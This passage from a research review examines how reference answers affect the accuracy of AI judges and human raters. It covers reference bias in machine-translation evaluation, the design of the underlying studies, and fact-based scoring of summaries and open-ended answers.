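Some AI judges are too strict, though. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Gemini rejected more than half of the correct answers when its instructions listed the kinds of defect to look for. In Han and colleagues' experiment, Opus was harsh without a reference, but Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of the wrong answers and rejected only 22% of the correct ones. Whether a judge is too strict or too lenient seems to depend on the model, the task and the prompt, so a reference can correct either error.

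### From AI judges to people

The direction of these results should apply to people more reliably than the size of the effect. The clearest cause of error that AI judges and people share is missing knowledge, which a reference supplies. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models that had answered a question wrongly could still judge other answers to it accurately when given a reference. People can do the same, as Bulian and colleagues' raters did when they compared short phrases.

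People who know less than the AI judges may gain more from a reference. Under the formula for free-text answers, a rater who would never get the answer alone (c = 0) has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, while a judge that would get it 70% of the time has 0.85. A reference that is right 95% of the time would bring both to about 0.98 if they compared answers with it perfectly. Real raters make mistakes in comparing, and many can search the web when they have no reference, so the actual difference would be smaller.

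Some of the gain for AI judges has no obvious counterpart in human raters. Krumdick and colleagues found that AI judges passed wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves, and that an expert's reference reduced this bias. Hired raters normally judge someone else's work, so they don't have this bias to begin with.

References may also help people less than AI judges because people get tired and take longer to read. When Han and colleagues had Opus grade 300 answers again, it gave the same verdict at least 97% of the time under every condition. Lyu and colleagues' annotators needed about three minutes per comparison even without a reference to read. A long reference adds to that time, and a tired rater may skim it or compare only the conclusions. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the share of errors the judge found fell by only 2 to 5 points when the right source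 was mixed with up to ten irrelevant documents. A person given the same documents would probably show a larger drop, or stop reading. But even a long reference could save time if the rater would otherwise have to do a long search.

People may also defer more than AI judges do to a reference that carries an expert's authority. An AI judge can draw on extensive knowledge from training to contradict the reference, rightly or wrongly, while a layperson may have no view of the subject. A correct reference could therefore improve a layperson's ratings more than an AI judge's, and a wrong one could harm them more. A specialist is more like the AI judge here, because they have grounds for overruling the reference.

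Finally, people and AI judges can differ in how much they demand of an answer. Chae and colleagues compared an AI judge with the two researchers who had rated legal answers while seeing the official answers. The AI judge failed 15% of the answers that the researchers passed, sometimes because an answer fit the facts but wasn't specific enough. In fewer than 1% of all cases, it passed an answer that they had failed. So an AI judge's rate of false rejections is a poor guide to how often people would reject the same answers.

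## Do raters mark down correct answers that are worded differently from the reference?

A reference shows the rater only one good answer, and other correct answers may be worded quite differently. The most direct evidence on whether raters mark those answers down comes from machine translation, but researchers disagree about what it shows.

Translation is a good way to study this question. In monolingual evaluation, a rater who reads only English judges a translation from Chinese by comparing it with a human translation, much as a layperson can judge a medical answer by comparing it with a doctor's. Researchers can check these ratings by having a bilingual rater judge the same translation against the Chinese source, without seeing a reference.

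Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, distinguish two ways a reference can mislead a rater. In reference-similarity bias, the rater scores a poor translation too high because it looks like the reference. In reference-dissimilarity bias, the rater scores a good translation too low because it looks different. For example, if the reference is "The minister resigned on Tuesday", similarity bias might raise the score of "The minister resigned on Thursday", which gets all but one word right. Dissimilarity bias might lower the score of "On Tuesday, the minister stepped down", which has the same meaning as the reference.

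### One hundred sentences, four references

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, had people judge the same translations against different references. They started from 919 Chinese news sentences, each translated into English by ten machine systems and four teams of professional translators. The teams all followed the same guidelines, which stressed faithfulness to the source, and editors proofread their work. Even so, the four human versions were not much alike. Their average similarity was 0.33, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and credits synonyms and paraphrases.

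The experiment used 100 machine translations. Twenty native English speakers, all professional translators or researchers in language-related fields, rated all of them. These raters were split into groups of five, and each group saw a different team's translations as references. Another five raters, who could read Chinese, saw the source text instead of a reference. The raters with a reference estimated how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

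Fomicheva and Specia chose the 100 sentences for which the references differed most in their similarity to the machine translation. This gave them a good chance of finding an effect of wording, but any effect they found would probably be smaller in a random sample.

They first compared how well pairs of raters agreed, using Cohen's kappa. The weighted version in the table counts ratings that are close as partial agreement, and the last column ignores one-point disagreements.

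| Pairs of raters who saw | Kappa | Weighted kappa | Ignoring one-point differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same reference | 0.197 | 0.373 | 0.662 |
| Different references | 0.163 | 0.330 | 0.597 |
| The source only | 0.190 | 0.336 | 0.643 |

Raters agreed more when they had the same reference, as we'd expect if the reference influenced their scores. But kappa differed by only 0.034, and agreement was poor even between raters with the same reference, so most of the disagreement must have come from something other than differences between the references.

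The average ratings differed more visibly. The next table gives them along with BLEU, an automatic score based on the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. It also shows how each team translated one sentence, which the machine had translated as "But all this is beyond the control of you."

| Reference | Average rating | BLEU | The reference for this sentence | Average rating of this sentence |
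|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.165 | But all this is beyond your control. | 3.4 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 0.137 | However, you cannot choose yourself. | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 0.168 | However, not everything is up to you to decide. | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.74 | 0.106 | But you can't choose that. | 2.8 |

The machine's sentence is clumsy, but it conveys the literal meaning of the Chinese. The five raters who saw the reference it nearly copies scored it highest. Leniency can't explain this, because those raters gave the lowest ratings overall. They scored this sentence 1.4 points above their own average, while each of the other groups scored it within 0.6 points of its own average.

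Fomicheva and Specia say that all four references carry the same message, which seems overstated. "Not everything is up to you" leaves open that some things are, whereas the machine's version rules that out. A rater who gave the machine's version 2 out of 5 against the third reference may have answered the question correctly, because the two differed in meaning. The score would still be unfair, but because of the reference's meaning, not its wording. The example was also picked as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

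Raters' reliance on the reference may also change as they work. Fomicheva and Specia split the session into five blocks and found that raters agreed more when they shared a reference in every block. The gap was smallest in the middle block, perhaps because raters had learned the task but weren't yet tired. By the end, their scores had become more uniform overall. Each block had only 20 sentences, though, so the evidence is limited.

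Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases raters. They recommended judging translations against the source, except in specialised tasks where few correct translations are possible.

### The error in the margins of error

Ma and colleagues reanalysed the data a year later and found that the published margins of error, about ±0.01 on each kappa, were far too narrow. Fomicheva and Specia had repeatedly drawn 20 pairs of raters from each category and measured how much the average kappa varied between draws. Their intervals should have contained 99% of those averages but contained far fewer. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the intervals to contain 95%, the interval for pairs who saw the same reference overlapped with the interval for pairs who saw different references.

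Ma and colleagues found other departures from the standard method, bootstrap resampling. The released code drew 50 samples, where 1,000 would be typical. It also drew pairs without replacement, and each sample had only 20 pairs when it should have had as many as the data contained (40 with the same reference and 150 with different ones). The intervals still overlapped after they had corrected everything.

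This removes the support for the original claim of statistical significance, but doesn't show that the reference had no effect. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the averages is significant. The 190 pairs also aren't independent, because they are drawn from only 20 people, each of whom appears in 19 pairs. A better check would shuffle the 20 raters among the four references many times and count how often a gap of 0.034 occurs by chance. Neither paper reports this check, although Fomicheva and Specia made their ratings public.

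Ma and colleagues also compared individual pairs of raters. The kappa of a pair with the same reference differed significantly from that of a pair with different references 13% of the time, compared with 12% when both pairs were from the same category. They take this as further evidence against bias, but the check isn't very sensitive. A kappa based on 100 sentences is imprecise, and ordinary differences between pairs would easily hide a shift of 0.034.

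### Harsh raters or harsh references?

The average ratings pose a separate problem. A simple model of a rating is

score = quality + rater effect + reference effect + noise

The rater effect is how lenient or harsh a person is in general, and the reference effect is how much a particular reference raises or lowers scores. All four groups rated the same 100 translations, so quality cancels out when we compare their averages. The difference between two groups is then

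difference = difference in average rater effect + difference in reference effect + noise

Each reference had its own five raters, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reference from the effect of the raters. The first group may have averaged 1.98 because its reference was hard to match or because its raters happened to be harsh. Adding more translations wouldn't help, since the same people would rate them against the same reference.

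Ma and colleagues argue that rater differences could explain the whole gap between groups. The highest and lowest group averages were 0.76 apart, but raters who shared a reference had individual averages up to 0.97 apart. They conclude that we can't infer anything about the references from the gap between groups.

Individual raters' averages vary more than averages of five raters, so that comparison isn't like for like. A rough calculation, which neither paper makes, shows the size of the difference. Within the four groups, the gaps between the harshest and most lenient rater were 0.55, 0.66, 0.91 and 0.97, or 0.77 on average. If rater averages follow a normal curve, the expected gap among five people is about 2.3 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 0.33. For an average of five raters, the standard deviation is 0.33 divided by √5, or about 0.15. The expected gap between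 the highest and lowest of four such averages is about 2.1 standard deviations, or roughly 0.3.

The actual gap of 0.76 is about two and a half times that. If the raters had been assigned at random, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a hundred experiments. Fomicheva and Specia had only 20 volunteers and don't say how they divided them up, so this is suggestive at best. But it counts against the idea that differences in how harsh the raters were explain the whole gap.

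Even if the references caused the gap, their wording may not be the reason. If raters rewarded similar wording, average ratings should have been highest with the reference that the machine translations most resembled. Judging by the BLEU scores in the table, they were instead highest with the fourth reference, which shared the least wording with the translations, and lowest with the first, which shared nearly the most. Four references are too few to establish a pattern, but these averages don't support a wording bias.

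References can affect ratings in other ways. If a translator spells out what the source only implies, the reference contains meaning that the machine's output may lack, and a rater who is asked how much of the reference's meaning got through will then give lower scores to everything. This distorts estimates of the machine's quality, but it affects similar and dissimilar wording alike. To detect a wording bias, researchers have to check whether particular outputs score higher with the references they resemble, as in the sentence about control.

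A different allocation of the same 20 people would have separated raters from references:

| | Sentences 1–25 | Sentences 26–50 | Sentences 51–75 | Sentences 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 1–5 | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 | Reference 4 |
| Raters 6–10 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 | Reference 4 | Reference 1 |
| Raters 11–15 | Reference 3 | Reference 4 | Reference 1 | Reference 2 |
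| Raters 16–20 | Reference 4 | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 |

Each rater uses every reference, so a harsh rater lowers the average scores for all four references equally. Every sentence is also rated against every reference, so researchers can check whether a translation scores better against the reference it resembles. Each rater still gives 100 ratings.

This precaution is worth taking because results can vary greatly depending on who the raters are. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports on two groups of people who marked translation errors under nearly identical procedures. The group that had met stricter qualification requirements found 3.34 errors per passage and spent about two and a half minutes on each, while the other group found 0.65 and spent 34 seconds.

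Researchers can also remove the rater effect by replacing the rater with a fixed scoring rule. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) did this in a multilingual benchmark, scoring the same outputs against two sets of reference answers. One set of outputs scored 4.95 points lower (out of 100) with the second set of references, and another set's score changed by 2.00 points. The Swedish scores showed no clear change. These differences come entirely from the references, but a scoring rule cannot recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing. The translation researchers disagree about whether people use their ability to do this.

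### A reference made from the output itself

Ma and colleagues also ran their own experiment using direct assessment, a method that became standard at WMT, the main annual machine translation competition. The rater sees one reference in grey with one machine translation below it in black, and rates how far they agree that the black text adequately expresses the meaning of the grey text. The scale runs from 0 to 100, without labels in between. Scores are standardised as distances from each rater's own average, to correct for some raters being harsher than others. Quality checks screen out careless raters, for example by including deliberately damaged translations that should score worse.

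The method's designers showed raters a reference and left out the source because far more people can do the task, and do it faster, if they need only one language. Bilingual raters also vary in how well they know the source language, and the designers expected crowdworkers who saw both texts to ignore the source or use it inconsistently.

For the new experiment, Ma and colleagues wanted a measure of quality that didn't depend on an unrelated reference, so they had professional translators correct each machine translation while looking at the source. The translators saw no reference and didn't know the purpose of the study. A corrected version should differ from the machine's only where the machine was wrong, so a good translation can't lose points for its choice of words. Crowdworkers then rated every machine translation against an ordinary reference and, separately, against its corrected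 version, with at least 15 ratings per translation for each comparison.

If raters had a strong dissimilarity bias, some translations would score well against the corrected version but badly against the ordinary reference. Similarity bias would produce the reverse. Ma and colleagues found very few translations with either pattern. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for the 100 Chinese–English translations from the earlier study and at 0.854 for 70 English–Spanish ones. BLEU, which does penalise legitimate differences in wording, correlated at only 0.399 and 0.588 with the scores against the corrected versions.

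This is good evidence that people don't just count matching words. The 100 Chinese–English sentences were chosen because their similarity to the references varied so much, but the crowdworkers gave most translations about the same relative score with either standard.

But a correlation of 0.885 is compatible with a moderate bias. If the scores against the corrected versions measured quality perfectly, everything else that influences the ordinary scores, including wording and random noise, would have a standard deviation about half that of quality (0.6 times for the Spanish translations). Noise surely accounts for a good part of this, but the experiment doesn't show how much. BLEU is also a weak baseline, because it is unreliable for single sentences even apart from its dependence on wording.

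An ordinary reference could also make raters harsher towards every translation by the same amount. Standardising the scores would hide this, because it subtracts each rater's average. The ranking of the translations wouldn't change, so the harshness wouldn't matter to someone comparing systems, but it would matter to a developer who accepts only answers above a fixed score.

Each language pair had one clear outlier. In the Chinese–English set, a good translation got a low score because the reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish set, the source was "A straightforward man", which the machine translated as "un hombre sencillo" (a simple man) and the human translator as "un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Both are acceptable, but they don't mean the same thing, and the machine lost points. Ma and colleagues reasonably say that one such case isn't evidence of a significant problem. Still,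 raters marked down a correct answer because it differed from the reference, and they couldn't know that the source allowed both meanings.

Some later papers misreport this study. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, say that it extended Fomicheva and Specia's finding and that raters showed stronger bias when the references were poor. Ma and colleagues didn't vary the quality of the references, and they concluded that there was no significant evidence of bias.

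### Raters with the source and raters with the reference

*Machine Translation Human Evaluation* (Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues, 2018) used much more data. Nine systems had each translated 603 TED talk sentences from Dutch into German and from Romanian into Italian. Bilingual linguists rated all the translations by direct assessment, seeing only the source in one condition and only a reference in the other. Professional translators had also corrected every translation against the source.

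Bentivogli and colleagues measured the real errors in each translation by counting the word changes needed to turn it into the nearest of its nine corrected versions. They also counted the changes needed to turn it into the reference. In the Dutch–German set, the translations were about 24 changes per 100 words from the nearest correction and about 66 from the reference. So well over half of the distance from the reference was legitimate variation, and a rater who counted every difference as an error would be wrong most of the time.

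The table shows how closely ratings followed each measure. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and 1 would mean that the ratings fell exactly in line with the number of changes. (The original figures are negative because more changes go with lower ratings.)

| Raters saw | Changes to nearest correction: Dutch–German | Romanian–Italian | Changes to the reference: Dutch–German | Romanian–Italian |
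|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| The reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

When raters could see the reference, their ratings followed real errors less closely and distance from the reference more closely, in both language pairs. Bentivogli and colleagues conclude that reference bias affects human raters as well as automatic scores.

This is the strongest evidence for the bias. Each language pair had over 5,000 translations, and both conditions used bilingual linguists, so a difference in language skills is an unlikely explanation. The effect is modest. Based on the squared correlations, distance from the reference accounts for roughly 13% of the variation in ratings when raters see the reference and roughly 4% when they don't. Real errors account for more, at about 20%.

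The result also can't show whether raters responded to wording or to meaning. A human translator may interpret a sentence freely, as with the sincere Spaniard, and a rater who sees only that version will mark down a more literal translation because its meaning is different. The raters with the source had an advantage here, because the translators who made the corrections had worked from the same text. A good answer gets a lower score either way, but telling raters to ignore differences in wording would help only if they were responding to wording.

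These experiments suggest that people mark down some correct translations for differing from the reference, though much less than a word-matching program would. Ma and colleagues' results rule out a very strong bias but are compatible with the modest bias in Bentivogli and colleagues' data.

### When machines seemed to equal translators

Even a modest bias can matter when two translations are close in quality. At WMT 2019, raters of German-to-English translations were given a human reference, so the organisers needed a second human translation to compare with the machine translations. Raters scored each translation separately against the reference, and several systems appeared to match the second human translation.

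In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) suspected that the second human translation had been rated lower because its wording differed from the reference. Its BLEU score against the reference was 21.9, compared with 35.9 for the best machine translation. He had three people rank the reference, the second human translation and the machine translation for 317 sentences, with the German source and surrounding sentences in view. The table gives the percentage of sentences on which each person preferred one or the other; the rest were ties.

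| Comparison | Translator 1 | Translator 2 | Non-translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation / machine | 46 / 34 | 57 / 35 | 19 / 66 |
| Reference / machine | 39 / 40 | 42 / 46 | 22 / 59 |
| Second human translation / reference | 49 / 35 | 56 / 37 | 30 / 40 |

Both translators preferred the second human translation to both the machine's and the reference. Toral concludes that reference bias seems to have contributed to the claim that machine and human translation were equal. If so, raters had marked down the best of the three translations because it differed from the weaker reference.

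But Toral changed several things at once. Most of the 2019 ratings came from crowdworkers and the rest from machine translation researchers, whereas two of his three raters were professional translators. His raters also saw more context and ranked the translations side by side. The third rater, who was not a translator, also had no reference but still preferred the machine translations by a wide margin. That suggests the raters' expertise mattered at least as much as the reference, although one person isn't enough to settle it.

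Toral also re-examined the 2019 claims that a machine had surpassed humans at translating English into German and that one had equalled them at translating English into Russian. The original raters had seen the source and no reference. Toral's raters found no significant difference between the machine and humans in German, and they overturned the claim of equality in Russian. Reference bias can't explain either reversal, so something else about the original ratings must have favoured the machines. It may have favoured them from German into English as well.

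### Rating translations without a reference

Some researchers have avoided the problem. To prevent reference bias, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) showed raters the source and no reference, which meant hiring bilingual raters. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), professional translators fluent in both languages rated a human translation alongside the machine ones instead of using it as the standard.

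This isn't always practical. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025), which covers translation from English and Hindi into 13 Indian languages, notes that bilingual raters are scarce for less common language pairs, while many people can compare a translation with a reference in their own language. Developers who need ratings of AI answers face a similar choice. Many questions have no source text, and the closest equivalent to a bilingual rater is an expert who can judge the answer directly.

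Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026, *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*) object on principle to evaluating translations without the source. They define an adequate translation as one that preserves the meaning of its source, including any ambiguity. Their example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which doesn't specify whose proposal it was. If the reference makes the proposal Mohan's, a rater who can't see the source will consider a translation vague if it keeps the ambiguity and wrong if it makes the proposal Ravi's. Even a fluent rater with excellent judgment would make the same mistake, because only the source shows that the sentence is ambiguous.

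They would let raters use a reference only as supporting evidence alongside the source. But raters shown both might not give priority to the source. Gain and colleagues tested this on automatic scoring models that take both texts as input. They kept a good translation fixed and swapped in either an unrelated source or an unrelated reference. With COMET, a widely used model, the wrong reference lowered the score about ten times as much as the wrong source. For two newer models, the ratios were only 1.5 and 1.3. These results are for software, not human raters, but they resemble what the designers of direct assessment expected of crowdworkers who had both texts.

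In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) had four professional translators at eBay rate translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese. The translators first rated the Portuguese text alone, with no source or reference, and rated it again a week later with the English source. They had the full document both times. Their average ratings hardly changed. In a test of one system, the averages were 3.7 and 3.8 out of 5, and in a second test of two systems, each system's averages were within 0.1 points of each other. Picinini and Castilho judged that 98% of the 333 reported errors could be detected from the Portuguese alone.

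Rating without a reference avoids reference bias, but the test was small, with 124 sentences, and the raters were experienced translators. Many of the errors were also easy to notice in a translation, such as the use of three different Portuguese words for the "wall" in "Great Wall". Although the averages were similar, one translator found 29 errors in a system's output without the source and only 13 with it.

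The errors that the translators couldn't see from the Portuguese left the text fluent and plausible. A steep mountain ridge became an "incredible" one. In a help page about buying without an account, the system dropped the sentence telling customers that they need an account to bid in an auction, and a reader couldn't tell from the remaining text that anything was missing.

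## What happens when many different answers are good?

Good translations of a sentence differ mostly in wording, but good summaries of an article can also differ in content, because each writer decides what to leave out. The same is true of advice, explanations and most long answers. A reference shows the rater one acceptable choice of content, and the rater has to decide how to judge an answer with different content.

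### Four ways to rate the same summaries

The most informative experiment on this is in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022). Twelve systems trained for summarization produced summaries of 100 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Online workers rated each summary using four methods, with three ratings per method.

| Method | What the rater saw | What the rater judged |
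|---|---|---|
| Prior | The summary alone | How good it seems as a summary of some longer article |
| Ref-free | The summary and the article | Whether it covers all the important points and only those |
| Ref-based | The summary and a reference summary | How similar their content is, whatever the wording |
| ACU | The summary, the reference and a list of facts from the reference | Whether each fact is present |

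The first three methods use a scale from 1 to 5. ACU stands for "atomic content unit", the study's term for a single fact. Liu and colleagues averaged each system's scores and correlated the averages across the 12 systems. The ACU scores in the next table include a length penalty, explained below.

| | Ref-free | Ref-based | ACU | Summary length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.926 | −0.061 | 0.048 | 0.833 |
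| Ref-free | | −0.247 | −0.093 | 0.875 |
| Ref-based | | | 0.762 | −0.550 |

Raters with and without the article ranked the systems almost identically, and both groups favoured longer summaries. Raters who compared summaries with a reference produced a different ranking. With only 12 systems, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.58 in either direction to differ reliably from zero. The correlation of −0.247 between the rankings therefore suggests no relationship rather than opposite preferences, and the −0.550 correlation with length falls just short of that threshold.

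That negative figure for length arises partly because the references average 55 words and every system averaged more than that. A longer summary probably contained more material that the reference lacked, so a rater asked about similarity should have marked it down. If the systems had written summaries of about 30 words, the longer ones would probably have scored better.

The same workers also rated summaries by GPT-3 and T0, two general-purpose language models, along with BART and BRIO from the original 12. These models are now outdated, but the reversal in their ranking is still instructive.

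| | Words | Prior | Ref-free | Ref-based | Share of reference facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.268 |
| BART | 69.5 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.367 |
| BRIO | 66.4 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.429 |
| T0 | 61.6 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.295 |
| Reference summaries | 54.9 | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

GPT-3 came first when raters had the article and last when they had the reference. The reference summaries came last when raters judged them like any other summary. Some gaps are small, such as the 0.10 between GPT-3 and T0. Liu and colleagues say they were looking for trends, not significant differences between systems.

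### Freed from taste, or tied to one summary?

Liu and colleagues treat these results as a warning about rating without a reference. Raters with the article were supposed to judge whether a summary covered its key points, but their scores nearly matched those of people who didn't have the article and couldn't have known its key points. For four raters who had each done about 20 examples, scores with the article correlated at 0.404 with their own scores without it, but at only 0.188 with other people's scores with it. Each rater's own taste predicted their scores better than other raters' scores did. GPT-3 had also been trained partly on outputs that people rated highly, so it may have learned to please raters. On this reading, a reference helps by keeping raters' taste for length and style out of their scores.

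The other reading is that raters with the reference judged resemblance to one short summary instead of quality. They never saw the article and only judged whether the two summaries were similar, so they could not reward a summary for including an important point that the reference lacked. BART and BRIO had been trained on summaries like these references and had learned to select similar content, while GPT-3 had no such training.

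The low scores of the reference summaries fit both readings. The references were also the shortest texts, and the Ref-free scores in the table rise in order of length. Length can't explain all the differences in score, though, because GPT-3 and BART wrote equally long summaries and scored 0.24 apart.

Raters may have preferred longer summaries partly because they were more complete, even by the reference's standard, and not just as a matter of taste. Across the 12 original systems, average length correlates at about 0.76 with the share of reference facts the summaries contain, before any length penalty. (This correlation is calculated from the published scores; Liu and colleagues don't report it.)

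*Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues, 2024) cites the experiment as evidence that rating without references suffers from length bias and low agreement. But agreement was only slightly higher among raters shown the reference (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27) than among those shown the article (0.22), and it was highest among those shown neither (0.35).

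Researchers could test the two readings by having every system write summaries of the same length. If raters who saw the article and raters who saw the reference then ranked the systems alike, length was the main problem. If they still disagreed, researchers would need an outside measure of quality. One such measure is how well people can answer questions about the article after reading only a summary, with the questions written by someone who had seen no summaries.

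It would also help to have five people each write a reference for every article. A system that ranked last against all five references would probably be missing something important. If its rank changed with the writer, the rating would depend heavily on which writer's choice of content it matched.

Finally, raters could judge how good the summary is while seeing both the article and the reference. None of the four methods did this, though it would be closer to rating AI answers with a reference in view, where raters are usually asked about quality.

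### Counting single facts

The ACU method replaces one broad comparison with many small ones. First, someone splits the reference into facts. For each sentence, they write down the main statement and then each further detail as a separate fact, with just enough context to make sense. Liu and colleagues wrote all the facts themselves, about 11 per news reference. Online workers then answered yes or no to whether each fact appeared in a summary, with the reference in view for context. The basic score is the share of facts found:

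f = |A_s| / |A|

Here A is the set of facts from the reference, and A_s is the set of those facts that appear in summary s. A summary could score well by repeating most of the article, so a second version of the score multiplies f by a length penalty:

penalty = exp(min(0, (1 − |s|/|r|) / α))

|s| and |r| are the numbers of words in the summary and the reference. If the summary is no longer than the reference, the penalty is exp(0) = 1 and changes nothing. For longer summaries it falls below 1, and it falls faster when α is small.

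Here is an invented reference of 40 words: "Northport council voted on Monday to close the Mill Street bridge for six months after engineers found cracks in two of its supports. Repairs will cost £4 million and will start in May. Buses will use the ring road instead." It contains eight facts:

1. Northport council voted to close the Mill Street bridge.
2. The vote was on Monday.
3. The bridge will close for six months.
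4. Engineers found cracks in the bridge.
5. The cracks are in two supports.
6. Repairs will cost £4 million.
7. Repairs will start in May.
8. Buses will use the ring road.

Suppose summary A contains six of these facts in 40 words, and summary B contains seven in 60 words. Summary C has 40 words: "Northport council voted to close the Mill Street bridge because engineers found cracks in it. An inspector had warned the council about the cracks two years earlier. During the closure, ambulances will take ten minutes longer to reach the hospital."

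| Summary | Words | Facts found | f | Penalty (α = 2) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | 60 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| C | 40 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

B drops below A because it used 20 extra words to include one more fact. This ranking depends on α. With α = 5, B would score 0.79 and beat A. Liu and colleagues set α to 2 for these news articles and to 5 and 0.5 for two other datasets, each time choosing the value that made the score as independent of length as possible. Choosing α this way assumes that longer summaries aren't better on average.

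The score for C shows a more basic problem. Someone who lives in Northport might find C the most useful of the three summaries, but it gets credit only for facts 1 and 4. The earlier warning and the slower ambulances add nothing to its score because the reference omits them. If the claim about ambulances were made up, the score would still be 0.25. Additions affect the score only when they make the summary too long, whether or not they are true, and that's a serious gap if the aim is to catch factual errors.

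A good summary can score low against another good summary. Suppose an article contains N equally important facts and a summary has room for k of them. If two writers each choose k facts at random, their summaries will share k²/N facts on average, so one will have an expected score of k/N against the other. That score is 0.8 if they choose 8 facts out of 10, but only 0.4 if they choose 8 out of 20, although the two summaries are equally good in both cases. Real writers agree more than this about which facts matter, but the score still falls as the number of reasonable selections grows.

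This makes the scores in the experiment hard to interpret. The best of the 12 systems included about 45% of the reference facts. Liu and colleagues didn't have a second person summarise the articles, so we don't know whether 45% is poor or close to what another competent writer would get.

Their example from a football match shows the same problem. According to the reference, Chelsea got no penalty when Arsenal's goalkeeper collided with Oscar, who came off at half-time. GPT-3's summary added that television pundits thought the collision deserved a penalty and that some would have given a red card. Raters who could see the article gave GPT-3's summary 4.00 and BRIO's 3.33. But GPT-3's summary included only 33% of the facts in the reference, compared with 77% for BRIO's. One fact it missed, that Oscar is Brazilian, counted as much as the referee's decision, though many readers would rather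 know what the pundits said.

The method's main advantage is that raters agree more. Alpha was about 0.76, compared with 0.27 when raters compared whole summaries with the reference. The two figures come from different amounts and kinds of data, but the gap is large. Since the reference alone made so little difference, the improvement probably comes from asking small yes-or-no questions. But although every rater would also agree that summary C in the bridge example contains two of the eight facts, their agreement doesn't show whether those eight were the right ones to include in the reference.

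Weights can keep a trivial fact from counting as much as a central one. The older Pyramid method, on which ACU builds, gave facts different weights and drew on several references. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) does something similar for long answers. It uses a language model to split a reference into points and weights them by importance. But weighting within one reference only changes how much the listed facts count, so an important fact missing from the list still gets no credit.

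### Advice, explanations and long answers

A summary is limited by the article it summarizes, but answers to open-ended questions often have no such limit. Lyu and colleagues tested AI models with instructions such as "What should I look for when buying a car?" A reference might mention fuel costs, service history and a test drive, while a good answer might cover insurance, safety ratings and boot space. The two wouldn't contradict each other, and a rater who treated every difference as a mistake would fail a helpful answer.

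*Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which someone calls 911 to report a break-in. The reference reply asks when it happened. Asking whether anyone is hurt or promising to send someone would be just as appropriate, but either reply would have almost nothing in common with the reference.

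A rater should distinguish an answer that contradicts the reference from one that includes something the reference doesn't cover. If the reference is right, a contradiction is good evidence of an error, but a claim's absence from the reference is not.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) shows what can happen without this distinction. In 624 answers to open-ended factual questions, pass-or-fail judging against references produced 5 false approvals and 66 false rejections, mostly where the references were incomplete. Answers that matched the reference were nearly always correct, but many that didn't match were correct too. The judging was automated. A human rater who knows the subject might recognize that some of the rejected answers are correct, but one who relies on the reference because they don't know the subject probably couldn't.

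People also disagree more about open-ended tasks. Without references, Lyu and colleagues' annotators agreed on the better response 60% of the time for open questions and 63% for both brainstorming and summaries, compared with 72% for questions about a supplied text and 74% for reasoning over numerical data. Raters can use a reference to settle a disagreement about a fact, but not about whether insurance matters more than boot space. If a reference makes them agree on that, they have probably just adopted its writer's preference.

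*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found a similar pattern when members of a research lab scored work that people had done with AI. The correlation between raters was 0.387 for images, where they saw a fixed target beside each submission. It was 0.280 for outreach messages and 0.226 for invented acronyms, which had no target. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the target may not be why raters agreed more on images.

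AI judges benefit from references on long answers, but the gains seem smaller than on short factual ones. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), a reference raised the judges' average accuracy from 53.3% to 58.7%. With both a reference and a rubric, accuracy was 57.9%. As described earlier, Gemini gained nothing from a reference when it checked news summaries for errors.

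Resemblance to a reference can still be a useful guide. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 AI judges choose between pairs of responses, with and without a GPT-4o response as a reference. The judges agreed with human choices 73.7% of the time without the reference and 79.1% with it. Even when the prompt told them to pick the response more similar to the reference, they agreed 77.7% of the time.

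In the news summaries, by contrast, similarity to the reference was almost unrelated to what people preferred. The quality of the references may explain the difference. Raters liked the news references least of all the texts they saw, while GPT-4o probably wrote responses much closer to what people wanted. The tasks also differed, and some of the pairs came from a dataset of carefully selected examples. So similarity may indicate quality when the reference is the kind of answer people prefer, but it still doesn't help raters recognize a good answer of a different kind.

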